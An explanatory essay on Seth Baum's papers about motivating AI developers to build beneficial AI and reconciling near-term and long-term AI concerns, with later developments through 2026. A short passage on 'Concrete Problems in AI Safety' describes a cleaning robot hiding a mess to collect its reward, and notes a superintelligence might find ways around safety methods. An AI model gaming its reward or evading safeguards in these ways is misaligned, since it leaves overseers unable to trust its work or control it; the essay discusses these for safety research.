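# Seth Baum and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute on promoting beneficial AI and reconciling near-term and long-term concerns

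## What is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and what dispute did its papers enter?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank that studies events that could badly harm or destroy human civilization, such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. According to GCRI, the two had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading professional society for people who study risk of any kind. Baum is still GCRI's executive director.

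Three of Baum's papers deal with the social side of making AI safe. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, examines how to motivate AI researchers to choose designs that are good for society, either through outside pressure or by changing what the researchers want. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that people worried about present AI and people worried about far more powerful future AI stop arguing over which matters more and work together on AI's effects on society. *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society* (2020) examines whether the period between the near term and the long term could be common ground. The first two papers appeared online in September 2016 and June 2017, each more than a year before its print issue, and were part of a debate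 then running in newspapers and magazines.

### The institute and its director

GCRI is a small organization. The largest grants listed in Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) are $250,000 each, and GCRI ended 2024 with what Baum called its "smallest team ever". GCRI studies much more than AI. In a question-and-answer session, Baum (2015) explained that the institute concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what other writers call existential risk.

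Before turning to AI, Baum earned degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, then a doctorate in geography from Pennsylvania State University in 2012. His dissertation, *Discounting Across Space and Time in Climate Change Assessment*, dealt with discounting, which means giving a harm or benefit less weight the further away it is. In the standard form, a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the same harm today, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. A harm one century away keeps about 5 percent of its weight at a rate of 3 percent, about 37 percent at 1 percent, and all of it at zero. Choosing the rate therefore settles much of the question of how much to spend on people not yet born, and a version of that question came up again in the dispute over AI.

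From 2010 to 2016 Baum also held posts at, or was affiliated with, Columbia University's Center for Research on Environmental Decisions. He credits his time there in the acknowledgments of the 2017 paper, and it is the source of the paper's method. Baum found little earlier research on how to get AI developers to build beneficial systems, so he drew on fields with a longer record, such as environmental protection, and on social psychology findings about why people follow or resist rules. GCRI treats such borrowing as its main contribution to the subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page describes "importing insights from other fields" and names climate change and nuclear weapons. The approach assumes that AI researchers respond to norms, messengers and rules much as other people do, which is plausible but can't be established by analogy.

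A second idea also came from the work on other risks. In a 2015 paper on the far future, Baum argued that people who want action on distant catastrophes should appeal to what decision-makers already care about, by looking for measures that also bring near-term benefits. The 2018 paper applies the same idea to AI.

### Near-term AI, long-term AI and superintelligence

Nearly all AI in the mid-2010s was narrow, meaning that each system did one kind of task, such as recognizing speech or labelling photographs. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can think across a wide range of domains at about human level or above. Baum takes his sense of "general" from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, his co-author on an earlier study of expert forecasts. Goertzel describes general systems as able to adapt themselves to changes in their goals or circumstances. He adds what he calls the core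 hypothesis of the field, that building general systems is a different kind of task from building narrow ones. If he is right, improving narrow systems will not by itself lead to AGI, and people who want AGI need a separate research program.

The term *superintelligence* goes further. In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) defined a superintelligent computer as one smarter than humans across a wide range of cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a stricter definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills.

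The 2018 paper uses "near-term" and "long-term" loosely, without attaching dates to either. Near-term AI is roughly what exists or is about to exist, such as self-driving cars and medical software. Long-term AI is radically transformative AI, chiefly superintelligence and brain emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain). Baum did not define the terms exactly until 2020.

### The dispute of 2014 to 2016

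Baum defines the *futurist* claim as "attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI" and the *presentist* claim as attention should go to existing and near-term AI. A person can hold both, and Baum admits that some experts do. The claims conflict only if attention or money spent on one is lost to the other.

The split existed before the dispute. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon, and in 1965 Good warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which self-improving machines would leave human intelligence far behind. When the early forecasts failed, the field went through a lean period known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned from grand predictions to narrow systems. Baum traces the presentist side to this period. The split regained attention in the 2010s because deep learning, the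 training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to work very well, and because Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

The book argued that a superintelligent system could do enormous damage and that work on preventing this should start long before anyone can build one. It was widely noticed, and public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears. (GCRI was no bystander here. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book for a special issue of the journal *Futures* that Baum co-edited, and in the same year GCRI received $100,000 for a study of safe paths to superintelligence, with the Future of Life Institute and Musk among the listed sources.)

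Many readers took the warning as a forecast that superintelligence was close, which the futurists repeatedly denied. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), an article on the World Economic Forum's site, said its authors expected human-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin anyway, because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades of study and coordination. By their reasoning, if that preparation takes about forty years, it should start now even if the systems are forty years away.

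Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. In Splinter's early 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He often repeated the comparison, including to *Wired* in May 2015 (reposted in Ciencia en Canoa's *Andrew Ng*, 2015) and at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 (reported in Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016).

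Baum's 2018 paper interprets the remark as saying that future AI is as "unimportant" as Martian overpopulation. Ng's argument in the longer interview was slightly different. He granted that an overcrowded Mars might one day be a pressing problem, with people dying of pollution, but said nobody in 2015 could do anything useful about it, since the technology that might turn dangerous did not yet exist and might not for centuries. He went further in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, where he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" and named job losses as the problem that deserved the effort.

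Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, objected on other grounds in June 2016. In the *New York Times* article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called the worry about superintelligence "hand-wringing" and a distraction from existing harms. Crawford argued that machine-learning systems were absorbing sexism and racism, and might be deepening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. One example was software for assessing criminal defendants in the United States, which the news organization ProPublica had found to be biased against African-Americans. Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might well be the biggest threat, but that for people who already faced discrimination, "the threats are here."

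The exchange with the most data came that autumn. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had arranged for the AI society AAAI to ask 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, a single question: when would we achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it? AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

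The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine on 2 November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Russell was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that applying a 25-year cut-off would also mean ignoring climate change. In a short response, Etzioni apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and otherwise left the disagreement to be settled by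 time.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a person can think a disaster is distant and still think it serious. Etzioni's figures were still a useful corrective to press coverage that made superintelligence sound imminent, since only six of the 80 respondents expected it within 25 years. But a fellow who expected it in 30 years had to give the same answer as one who, like Ng, was thinking of hundreds of years, and that difference is central to the argument about preparation time. The comparison with climate change doesn't refute Ng either. In 2016 scientists knew what was warming the planet and which emissions to cut, whereas Ng complained that nobody knew what the dangerous machine would look like.

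In a *Bulletin* column published on 6 October, between Etzioni's article and the reply to it, Baum suggested that the two camps had more in common than they thought.

### What moved each side

In the 2018 paper, Baum looks for the motives behind these exchanges. He relies on informal evidence from reading the two factions' writing, watching them and talking with them, and reports no survey or interviews.

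Baum finds two kinds of futurist. Some want to build general intelligence because it is a long-standing ambition of their field, and accept that their work may have little practical use for years. Others start from ethics and arrive at AI later. They reason that if all human lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them than there are people alive now. Even a small chance of losing them is then a very large expected loss. With invented numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing ten billion future lives is an expected loss of ten million. For these futurists, long-term AI competes for priority with nuclear war, global warming and other threats to civilization as a whole, and biased software seems minor by comparison. Baum notes the irony that this ranking rests on the same principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias.

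Baum says future AI is worth attention as long as there is "some nonzero probability" of such a catastrophe. This test rules out very little, because almost any disaster meets it. A choice between causes should depend instead on how far present work would lower the probability, and Ng's remark about Mars applies here. If present work would not lower it at all, the number of future lives makes no difference. A futurist has to show that useful work is available today, as the World Economic Forum article tried to do by pointing to lists of studies that researchers could already take up.

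Baum describes presentists as mostly practical people who want to work on systems that exist and who regard talk of superintelligence as untestable and therefore outside normal science. They also have reputations to protect. Baum cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote that researchers avoided human-level AI for fear of losing their respectability. They had reason to worry, because the field had gone through cycles of hype and disappointment. Presentists who take up social questions focus on urgent harms such as discrimination, unsafe medical devices and lost jobs. They find an audience easily because voters and officials also think mostly about the near term.

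This fits Ng better than it fits Crawford. Baum describes presentists as people who begin with an interest in a certain type of AI and then apply it to social issues. Crawford's article starts with inequality and moves to the software that may be making it worse. Her complaint is partly about who gets to decide which dangers count, and a wish to be practical or respectable does not explain that.

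Baum also describes a large group of AI researchers who take no part in the argument about social harms. They judge work by its intellectual merit, which wins grants and gets papers into top journals, and consider AI's effects on society someone else's job.

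## How can AI developers be moved to build beneficial AI?

The 2017 paper is about researchers who leave AI's effects on society to someone else. Baum separates the technical challenge of designing AI that is safe and good for society ("beneficial AI") from the social challenge of getting developers to use those designs.

Baum had encountered this attitude himself. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, published a conversation between him and Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Baum recalled that when he raised social questions with fellow engineers, they listened and then told him to get back to work. He also cited Stuart Russell, who wanted AI researchers to take social effects as seriously as civil engineers take keeping bridges up. Civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because staying up is part of what they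 mean by a bridge.

Amodei agreed only in part. He said research depends on specialization, and he didn't mind if a large share of the field wanted only to build better speech recognizers, so long as enough other people worked on the consequences. That is a fair objection to any plan to convert a whole profession. But how many people are enough depends on their roles. A few specialists can write a safety test, but whoever decides whether to release the system has to care about the result.

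### Pressure from outside

Baum calls measures extrinsic when they come from outside the AI community, as government regulations usually do. They can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which reward or penalize them. Both are based on the assumption that developers would otherwise choose differently, so someone has to check compliance and punish breaches.

Baum doubts that incentives avoid resistance, even if they seem gentler than constraints. American environmentalists proposed pollution taxes partly to suit companies that disliked outright limits, but industry has largely fended off the taxes too. Baum also thinks penalties on finished technology are not always enough. Rules for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe have to take effect before release, because no fine could make up for the damage and, in the extreme case, no one would survive to collect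 it.

Baum also argues that the reactions of the people an extrinsic measure governs can decide whether it succeeds. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. By contrast, some people expect that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burnings, in protest. Something similar happened when the federal Flag Protection Act took effect in October 1989 and protesters burned flags in defiance. The Supreme Court struck down the law the next year.

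Neither example fits AI closely. Passers-by can see a dog owner leave a mess, but even colleagues may not see a shortcut in training a model. Burning a flag is a public statement, so a ban gives it extra meaning. A company that skips a safety test isn't making a statement and would rather nobody knew, so backlash in AI is more likely to take the form of quiet evasion.

Suppose a law requires a long safety test before each release, and engineers at one company respect it because colleagues they admire helped to design it. They run the test on the version that customers will get, report odd results that the law doesn't cover, and suggest harder questions for next year. Engineers at another company who resent the law as the work of ignorant outsiders can tune the model to the test questions, or stop looking for faults as soon as it passes, and their company still files the same certificate as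 the first.

Such a law is worse than useless if resentment lowers the value developers place on testing by more than the expected fine. Let *c* be the cost of an honest test, *b* the value that the developers themselves place on testing, *p* the chance that a regulator catches a sham test and *F* the fine. The developers test honestly if *b* + *pF* is at least *c*. With invented figures, let *c* be $3 million, *F* $10 million and *p* 10 percent, so the expected fine is $1 million. A team with *b* at $2.5 million skips the test without the law but runs it with the law. If the law annoys the team so much that *b* drops by $1.5 million, however, *b* + *pF* is only $2 million and the team cheats.

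A more conscientious team, with *b* at $3.2 million, was testing honestly before the law. After the same drop, its total is $2.7 million, and it stops testing honestly. The law does harm in this case because it reduces the team's goodwill by more than the expected fine makes up for. Doubling the fine would get both teams to test honestly, provided it didn't annoy them further. So lawmakers have reason to consider how developers will react, but this isn't an argument against enforcement.

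### Changing what developers want

Dedicated intrinsic measures try to raise *b* directly. Baum claims they are "at least as important" as extrinsic measures, which is weaker than saying they work better or that regulation is futile.

Baum starts with social norms. People tend to do what their colleagues do and approve of, so he wants to build up groups of AI researchers who openly favor beneficial designs, and to hold meetings where that is the normal view. The messenger also matters, because developers are more likely to listen to someone they respect. Baum also looks for allies among organizations that have their own reasons to need safe AI. Car manufacturers and the military don't want machines that fail unpredictably, and researchers want funding from them.

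Describing advanced AI as a winner-takes-all race gives each developer a reason to hurry. Baum would have people stress that a careless race is likely to end in an unsafe system, which benefits nobody. He would also treat developers as good people who sometimes do bad things, because accusing them invites them to defend themselves, and he would assure them that safety work does not threaten their jobs.

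Stigma conflicts with that advice because it works by making people ashamed of a kind of AI. It also blurs the line between extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Baum counts social sanctions as extrinsic because they are penalties, but notes that they can also build norms. A researcher who avoids a project for fear of colleagues' contempt may later come to believe the project is wrong, and an observer could not easily tell when the motive changed.

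Public commitments rely on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own stated beliefs. A researcher who has declared support for safe AI and then hears that their work falls short can relieve the discomfort by changing the work. Many AI researchers signed the Asilomar Principles of 2017, a list of commitments. The first principle calls for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" (Conn 2017, *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). That wording is so broad that a signatory could build almost anything and feel consistent, so a pledge has to be specific enough to break if it is to cause dissonance.

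*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents had high trust in scientific and international organizations to shape AI in the public interest, but little in national militaries. The military may therefore be a poor messenger, even if it is a good source of funds. A strong majority also wanted the field to give safety research more priority, which suggests that by 2019 many researchers already held, or at least reported, the attitude that Baum hoped to spread.

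### The psychology behind the argument

Baum supports these proposals with experiments from social psychology, which vary in quality. The idea that rewards can weaken a person's own motivation goes back to Edward Deci's *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) describe its three experiments in detail in *Beyond Reinforcement*. In the first, 24 people worked on three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions, and half of them received $1 per solved puzzle in the second session only. During an eight-minute break in the first and last sessions, participants could read magazines or do whatever else they liked, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Between those two sessions, the paid group's free time on the puzzles fell more than the unpaid group's.

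The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. The third experiment repeated the puzzles with praise instead of money, and the praised group stayed interested while the control group's interest declined.

Ryan and his colleagues acknowledge that this evidence was weak, with small groups that differed from the start and a first result that was only marginally significant. Calder (1975) had already listed problems with Deci's methods in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*. Better evidence came from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, in which Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for completing a task lowered people's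 later free-choice engagement by 0.36 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, while positive feedback raised it by 0.33.

A 1994 analysis by Cameron and Pierce found that extrinsic rewards do minimal damage to intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) rejected that conclusion in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, attributing it to serious flaws in the analysis. The direction of the effect is still more certain than its size.

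For AI policy, the timing of the effect Deci found matters more than its size. He measured what people did after a reward had stopped, and never denied that strong rewards change behavior while they last. A safety law is supposed to stay in force, so his finding is more relevant to temporary schemes, and perhaps to the parts of a developer's work that no inspector sees, which are reasonably similar to the free-choice break in his experiment.

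On norms, Baum cites *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007), an experiment in which researchers left notes on the doors of about 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each note compared the household's electricity use with the neighborhood average. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. Adding a smiling face to the light users' notes removed most of that increase. The main result has held up on a larger scale. Hunt Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) compared households that were mailed such comparisons with households that were not, about 600,000 in all, and found that the mailings cut electricity use by about 2 percent. The light users' response suggests that telling careful AI laboratories how little testing their rivals do could make them less careful.

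The evidence for public commitments comes from *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992), a study of 80 women leaving a university swimming pool. Some of them answered questions that reminded them of their own wasteful habits, then signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers. They showered for about 220 seconds on average, against about 300 for women who did neither. The researchers timed only one shower, a few minutes after the signature, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of a pledge made years earlier. The evidence for the wider theory of cognitive dissonance has also weakened. In 2024, a project across 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants, repeated a classic procedure in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who freely chose to write it did not change their attitudes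 more than those who were told to.

The weakest support for Baum's case is Vohs, Mead and Goode (2006), *The Psychological Consequences of Money*, which reported nine experiments in which subtle reminders of money made people less willing to ask for help or give it. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015) repeated four related experiments and found no effect. Lodder and colleagues (2019) combined 246 money-reminder experiments and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but also clear signs that failed studies had gone unpublished. Baum's case does not depend on this finding, since Deci's work concerns real payments.

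### From swimmers to AI developers

None of these experiments had AI developers as subjects. A developer is typically well paid and works in a team, for a company with competitors, and someone else may make the important decisions. The closest work is *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, in which Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) consider what leads developers to explain and justify their decisions unprompted, for example by documenting them. Starting from Deci's later theory, they propose that rewards make developers feel more competent and more free, that sanctions have the opposite effect, and that people who feel competent and free are more forthcoming. They were still planning their experiment with developers, so there are no results.

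After reviewing 24 studies of sanctions, Nguyen and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report faults. Some companies have extended these bounties to bias in AI systems. This recommendation also fits poorly with the theory, because bounties pay for completed tasks, an arrangement that lowered later motivation in the 128 studies. Bounties may still be worth having for the faults they uncover, but they are a doubtful way to make people care about those faults.

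*Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* cites a Pew survey in which 56 percent of AI experts predicted that AI would have positive effects on society. Developers who believe this may think they are already building beneficial AI. They have the motive Baum wants but dispute whether their own product is dangerous, a further difficulty that no experiment on motivation addresses.

### Motivated staff in 2026

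By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI employed many people who had joined to make AI safe, so the value of such motivation no longer had to be judged by analogy. That autumn several of them left. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) in *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026) in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

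On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press (October 2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

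These cases are poor evidence of how often motivated staff succeed, because people who resign in protest make news, while someone who talks a manager into delaying a release usually leaves no public trace. But the cases do show that an employee can want beneficial AI very much and still lose the argument. The *b* in the earlier arithmetic belongs to people who don't make the decision.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), published the day before the dismissals. Baum's paper gives reasons for and against leaving. Mass departures would stigmatize the companies, and other developers respect former insiders as messengers. But the colleagues who stay would lose the people who upheld the norm, and if the most worried staff leave first, the average level of worry inside falls with each departure.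 Whether leaving helps depends on how hard those people are to replace and whether anyone outside has the power to act on what they say.

Investors make the insiders' position harder, since delaying for safety costs shareholders money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the same pressure between companies. Each may be tempted to cut corners while the others are careful. Legal penalties could sharply reduce that temptation, which a change of attitude in one company does not do.

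Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum offered a partial answer in *Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2021). They describe nine types of actor who can steer a company toward the public interest even when that conflicts with profit. Managers, workers and investors act from inside the company, while outside actors include competitors, nonprofits, the media and governments. One example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and the press covered the story. Google let the contract lapse while the workers had allies and public attention. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

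State laws now put some outside pressure on developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to provide safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Such a fine is trivial for a company of that size and will deter little by itself.

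The whistleblower clause is more promising, and it supports Baum's claim that extrinsic measures depend on intrinsic ones. The state cannot watch every training run, but it can protect employees who report what they see, and only employees who care will take that risk. Intrinsic measures also depend on extrinsic ones, because without legal protection a conscientious employee may have no option except to resign. It is too early to tell whether developers respect these laws or resent them.

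### From experts to citizens

Since 2025 Baum has shifted his focus from AI researchers to the general public. In a statement for the 250th birthday of the United States, Baum (2026) traces much of the country's difficulty with catastrophic risk to about the 1970s, when Americans became more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and less active in civic life. He also criticizes risk experts like himself for mostly giving politically neutral advice straight to government officials, which he says "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and leaves no organized public to push back when officials go wrong. He now wants experts to help organize and mobilize citizens.

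Baum draws his evidence from history. Citizens across the United States campaigned for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, and Baum thinks they helped end the Cold War. Climate advocates fell short in the 2010s when they focused on insiders, and succeeded after they engaged the grassroots. These cases can't show what would have happened without the campaigns, and the end of the Cold War had many causes. Baum admits that citizens can campaign for the wrong things, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

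His AI example is public opposition to data centers, which he says is shifting policy and hurting the companies' business models. The November 2026 elections supported his claim about policy. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire (November 2026) reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. But the opponents complain mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A town that keeps out a data center may slow a company down, but it has no say in how the company designs its models. Citizens who want safer designs need to demand something that concerns design, such as independent testing, and they need experts to help them frame that demand.

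The new work mostly adds to the 2017 paper. Organizing citizens also relies on norms and trusted messengers, and the laws citizens win will still depend on how developers react. But Baum has revised his view of power. In 2017 he treated developers as the people to win over and their resentment as a danger to any rule imposed from outside. He now welcomes public pressure that costs AI companies money, whether or not their staff approve, so developers' consent is useful, but policy no longer has to wait for it.

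## Can people worried about present AI and future AI work together?

Public pressure can change how companies design AI only if the people applying it agree on what to ask for. Baum's 2018 paper addresses how experts might reach such agreement. Presentists and futurists can both support a measure that reduces harm from today's systems and also lowers the risk from far more capable ones. They can do so for different reasons, without settling whose concern matters more. In such cases, Baum writes, "either position yields the same prescriptions". The argument is sound for such measures, but it depends on finding them.

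### Near-term reasons for long-term measures

Baum had already applied the idea to catastrophes in general. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) accepts the argument from future lives but doubts that it motivates many people. One study he cites found that people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8 percent a year. At that rate, one life today counts as much as about 2,200 lives a hundred years from now.

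He therefore looks for other motives. A *co-benefit* is a gain unrelated to the catastrophe. For example, energy-efficient buildings cut greenhouse gas emissions but also save their owners money. *Mainstreaming* means adding protection to something people already do, as when a coastal town includes storm surges in its ordinary planning. Better public health systems help in pandemics of every size, so people can support them without agreeing on how bad a pandemic could get. Baum's AI example is a system reliably friendly to humanity, which could help with other social problems and so appeal even to people who don't fear AI.

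Baum also concedes that some measures, such as giving up a dangerous technology and the good it might do, require such large sacrifices that only the far future may justify them. The 2018 paper doesn't return to this problem, which considerably limits the truce. Presentists and futurists can easily agree to test medical software more thoroughly. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a futurist who expects any superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, needs people to agree to stop developing it, and a presentist who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to give up the technology's benefits. The difficulty shrinks if the catastrophe could come soon, because people alive today would be among the victims.

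### Intellectualists and societalists

Baum wants to replace the division between presentists and futurists with one between *intellectualists*, who want to develop AI for its own sake, as a scientific achievement, and *societalists*, who want to develop it for its effects on society. Each of the old factions contains both kinds. A futurist who pursues general intelligence because it is the field's grand dream is an intellectualist, and so is a presentist who only wants a better speech recognizer. Crawford and Bostrom, who disagree about which dangers matter, are both societalists.

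Societalists can still do first-rate science, and they will still disagree about which effects deserve the most attention. Baum regards this as ordinary politics, in which people can bargain and compromise. He would group people by their concern for society instead of the period they focus on, mainly because that concern is easier to defend than a preference for one period over another, since scientists are bound by morality like everyone else.

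He illustrates the change by rewriting a passage from Crawford's *New York Times* article. In the original, Musk, Bostrom and others warn of machines smarter than humans, and their warnings attract millions of dollars and many conferences. Crawford calls this a distraction from inequality and discrimination. In Baum's version, prominent people celebrate AI as a triumph of science, and the celebration is the distraction. He keeps Crawford's point about inequality at work, at home and in the courts, and adds unsafe medical products, self-driving cars and military uses. He ends with a possible threat to human existence, which puts Crawford on the same side as the people she criticized.

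But Baum gets this result partly by leaving out Crawford's sentence about sexism and racism in machine-learning algorithms and by naming no one in place of Musk and Bostrom. Crawford had complained that affluent white men's fears were setting the agenda, and adding more fears to the list doesn't address that complaint. It is also hard to tell who the new opponents are, because Baum quotes nobody who thinks society should celebrate AI and do nothing more.

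### Norms, technical research and policy

Baum proposes three activities for the new alliance. One is to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, starting with near-term issues such as biased software, which researchers find easier to take seriously. He expects futurists to benefit because researchers who care about the effects of today's systems will still care when more advanced ones arrive. He also expects some researchers to think harder about ethics and extend their concern to future generations, as many futurists did.

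The premise most likely to be wrong is that the norms will last. Baum compares them with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, but laws and mass movements supported those. Google's pledge not to work on weapons, which its own employees had pressed for, lasted less than seven years. Ethical reflection also needn't lead researchers to put future people first. A researcher who decides that society owes most to its worst-off members may conclude that injustice today comes first.

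For technical research, Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which describes five ways a system can do unintended harm. A cleaning robot can illustrate all of them:

- It knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects).
- It hides a mess instead of cleaning it up, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess (reward hacking).
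- It does too much for a person to check every action (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously in a factory (distributional shift).

In his 2016 column, Baum applied the problem of side effects to both near-term and long-term AI. A drone sent to kill terrorists may also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade stocks might attack people. Amodei told Baum that the distinction was unnecessary for this research, and that people on both sides had praised the paper.

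But futurists will gain as much as presentists only if solutions that work on weak systems also work on much stronger ones. If Goertzel is right that building general AI is a different kind of task from building narrow AI, a method that keeps a robot from breaking vases may be little use against a superintelligence, which could find ways around it that the robot couldn't. In that case, the shared work would give presentists working tools but would mainly help futurists organize their questions.

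Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, suggest joint work that depends less on that premise. Safety researchers have developed ways to examine what happens inside a model, and ethics researchers could use them to look for bias. Researchers from both fields could also build a shared test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to break its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly.

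Baum's third activity is policy. Laws on near-term AI create government jobs for people with technical training and require lawyers and officials to learn about the technology, so experienced staff will be in place when harder problems arise. High private-sector salaries make it difficult for governments to hire experts, but Baum hopes strong norms will lead some to accept lower pay. Lawmakers can also set up lasting institutions and choose wording general enough to still apply as the technology changes, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society".

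A rule that general would be almost impossible to enforce, because a company, a trade union and a judge could each pick a different design as the most beneficial. A precise rule is easier to enforce but goes out of date. An agency that keeps rewriting precise rules would avoid both problems, provided it keeps its budget and its independence from the industry. Near-term thinking can also leave gaps in a law. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, note that the European Union's AI Act, then in preparation, judged how serious a risk was by the area in which people use a system. That approach suits software that controls a water supply, but they thought it insufficient for understanding all AI risk.

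### Three later proposals

Baum looks for activities that benefit both sides. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) instead emphasizes how each side's work affects the other's. Research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now could change long-term outcomes, and people working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. This argument gives futurists a reason to care about a near-term policy even when it has no long-term benefit, because a bad early decision may be hard to undo.

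Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the two categories themselves. They find four separate questions mixed together in the terms "near-term" and "long-term":

- Capabilities: does the work concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
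- Extremity: does the work cover effects of every size or only very large ones?

Each of these is a matter of degree. Baum defines his two factions by capabilities alone, but he explains why many futurists care about AI mostly in terms of extremity.

The software for assessing criminal defendants that Crawford criticized is a present-day system, but its effects may be long-term, because harsher sentences could deepen inequality for generations. Baum thought present cases of racial bias might have little long-term effect, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to find out whether injustices from current algorithms could become irreversible. Presentists and futurists could both study that question, which is easy to overlook when they are treated as two separate camps. Prunkl and Whittlestone advise researchers to say which sense of "long-term" they mean, state their assumptions and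 learn why others have different priorities.

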